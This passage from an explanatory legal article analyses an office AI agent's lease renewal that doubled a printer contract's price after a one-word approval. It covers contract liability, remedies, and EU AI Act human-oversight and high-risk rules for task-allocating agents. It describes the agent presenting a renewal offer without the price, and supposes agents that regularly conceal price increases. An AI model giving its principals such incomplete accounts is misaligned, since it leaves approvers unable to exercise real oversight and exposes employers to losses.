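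His failure to read the terms is unlikely to undo the contract. Section 14 removes the objection that no person reviewed what the Bot accepted. If he had accepted the renewal on the website himself, ordinary contract law would generally have held the company to terms he hadn't read.

Suppose Omar never answered and the Bot renewed the lease anyway. The supplier's website would have received the same acceptance from the same account. The provider would argue that Omar's login had given the Bot enough access and authority, and if that argument failed, it could still rely on the liability clause. Omar's "yes" therefore matters most inside the company, where his manager would have much less reason to blame him for a renewal he never approved.

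#### Who could have prevented it

Omar could have opened the terms, which would have taken a few minutes. An administrator's "Ask first" rule for legal terms would have helped only if the card showed the price and Omar read it. xAI could design its Bots to include the old and new prices in any offer to renew a contract. The supplier could have pointed out the price increase.

xAI's change would do the most good because it would protect every customer. But being able to prevent a loss doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. The company had promised to use appropriate human review before a legal commitment, and it would struggle to describe a one-word reply to a question with no price in it as appropriate review.

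#### Who bears the loss

If the contract stands, the company owes the supplier $24,000. Its real loss depends on what it would have done otherwise. If it could have leased the same printers from another supplier for $15,000, the mistake cost $9,000. If prices have doubled everywhere and the company needs printers, it may have lost nothing.

The quickest remedy is to ask the supplier to cancel, which it may do to keep a customer. The special rule on mistakes probably won't help, because Omar didn't make an error on the supplier's website. The general law of mistake is more promising if the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong. A price of $120,000 might look like a typing error, but a doubled price may simply be a price rise.

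To recover the money from the provider, the company would have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. One offer that left out a price probably isn't enough. The claim would be stronger if the provider had known that Bots regularly concealed price increases and had done nothing about it. Whether the company could recover anything from Omar depends on employment law and his contract. Many employers would presumably absorb the loss and change the approval rules.

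### The EU's human-oversight duties

A European company in the same position wouldn't have broken the EU AI Act's human-oversight rules by letting Omar approve the lease without reading it. Those rules cover only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain uses in employment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, but not most office work, such as leasing printers.

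Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. "Allow once" buttons alone wouldn't be enough, because people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

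Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Action Recording's 90-day retention would fall short, so an employer would probably need to export its own copy.

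None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. But the amended Act already requires organisations to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI. Training Omar to look for the price before he says yes would be a sensible measure.

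#### Why initiative doesn't decide the matter

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) bases classification on the purpose the developer intends for a system, so an office agent isn't high-risk merely because it is proactive. A Bot that looks for unpaid invoices without being asked is normally outside the high-risk category. A system that ranks job applicants is normally inside it, even if it runs only when a recruiter presses a button, and adding a human approval step doesn't change that.

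The developer's advertising is part of the evidence. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. This could matter to xAI, which markets Grok Bot for a very wide range of office work. The Grok Bot Terms don't exclude decisions about employees, although the accompanying acceptable use policy might. Excluding such uses wouldn't be enough if the company's own examples encouraged them.

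The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

### A Team Bot that hands out work

The employment category includes systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor or evaluate how people perform or behave at work. A Team Bot that learns how colleagues work and then assigns them tasks could easily fall within it.

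The European Commission gives the example of a law firm whose AI system scores lawyers on their billing hours, how quickly they finished earlier assignments, how promptly they answer email, and whether they join voluntary activities. The system uses these scores to distribute client work. It is high-risk because the lawyers who get the complex and visible cases have better chances of promotion. A system that considers only who is available, or who holds a required professional licence, is not in the high-risk category.

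Applied to a Team Bot that distributes customer requests, the draft suggests these results:

| How the Team Bot hands out requests | Likely result |
|---|---|
| To whoever is free, according to the scheduling tool | Not high-risk |
| To someone with the licence that the job requires | Not high-risk |
| To whoever usually replies fastest or gets the best ratings | High-risk |
| It posts each request for anyone to take, and nobody loses out by ignoring it | Probably not high-risk |
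| It gives fewer good requests to people who have declined some | High-risk |

A harder case is a Bot that sends Acme's questions to Priya because she handled the last one. Her knowledge of the customer could count as a neutral job requirement. But if the Bot chooses her because the last conversation went well, it has begun to judge her performance. The Bot's memory of that conversation could support either reason, and the employer may not know which one the Bot used.

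Making the Bot ask first may not change the result, because its suggestions about who should do what still shape people's careers if a manager accepts nearly all of them. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and a Bot that keeps a record of each colleague's speed and reliability probably does. The employer also couldn't avoid the rules by having one Bot record reply times and another assign the work, because the Commission would treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose together as a single system.

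The employer could also take on more than a deployer's duties. Suppose xAI clearly excluded employment decisions from Grok Bot's intended purpose, and a department head then wrote in a Team Bot's job description, "Give urgent customers to whoever closes requests fastest." The European Commission says an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the developer's obligations. These include designing the system for effective human oversight, which would be difficult for an employer that can't choose Grok Bot's model or change how Auto Review works.
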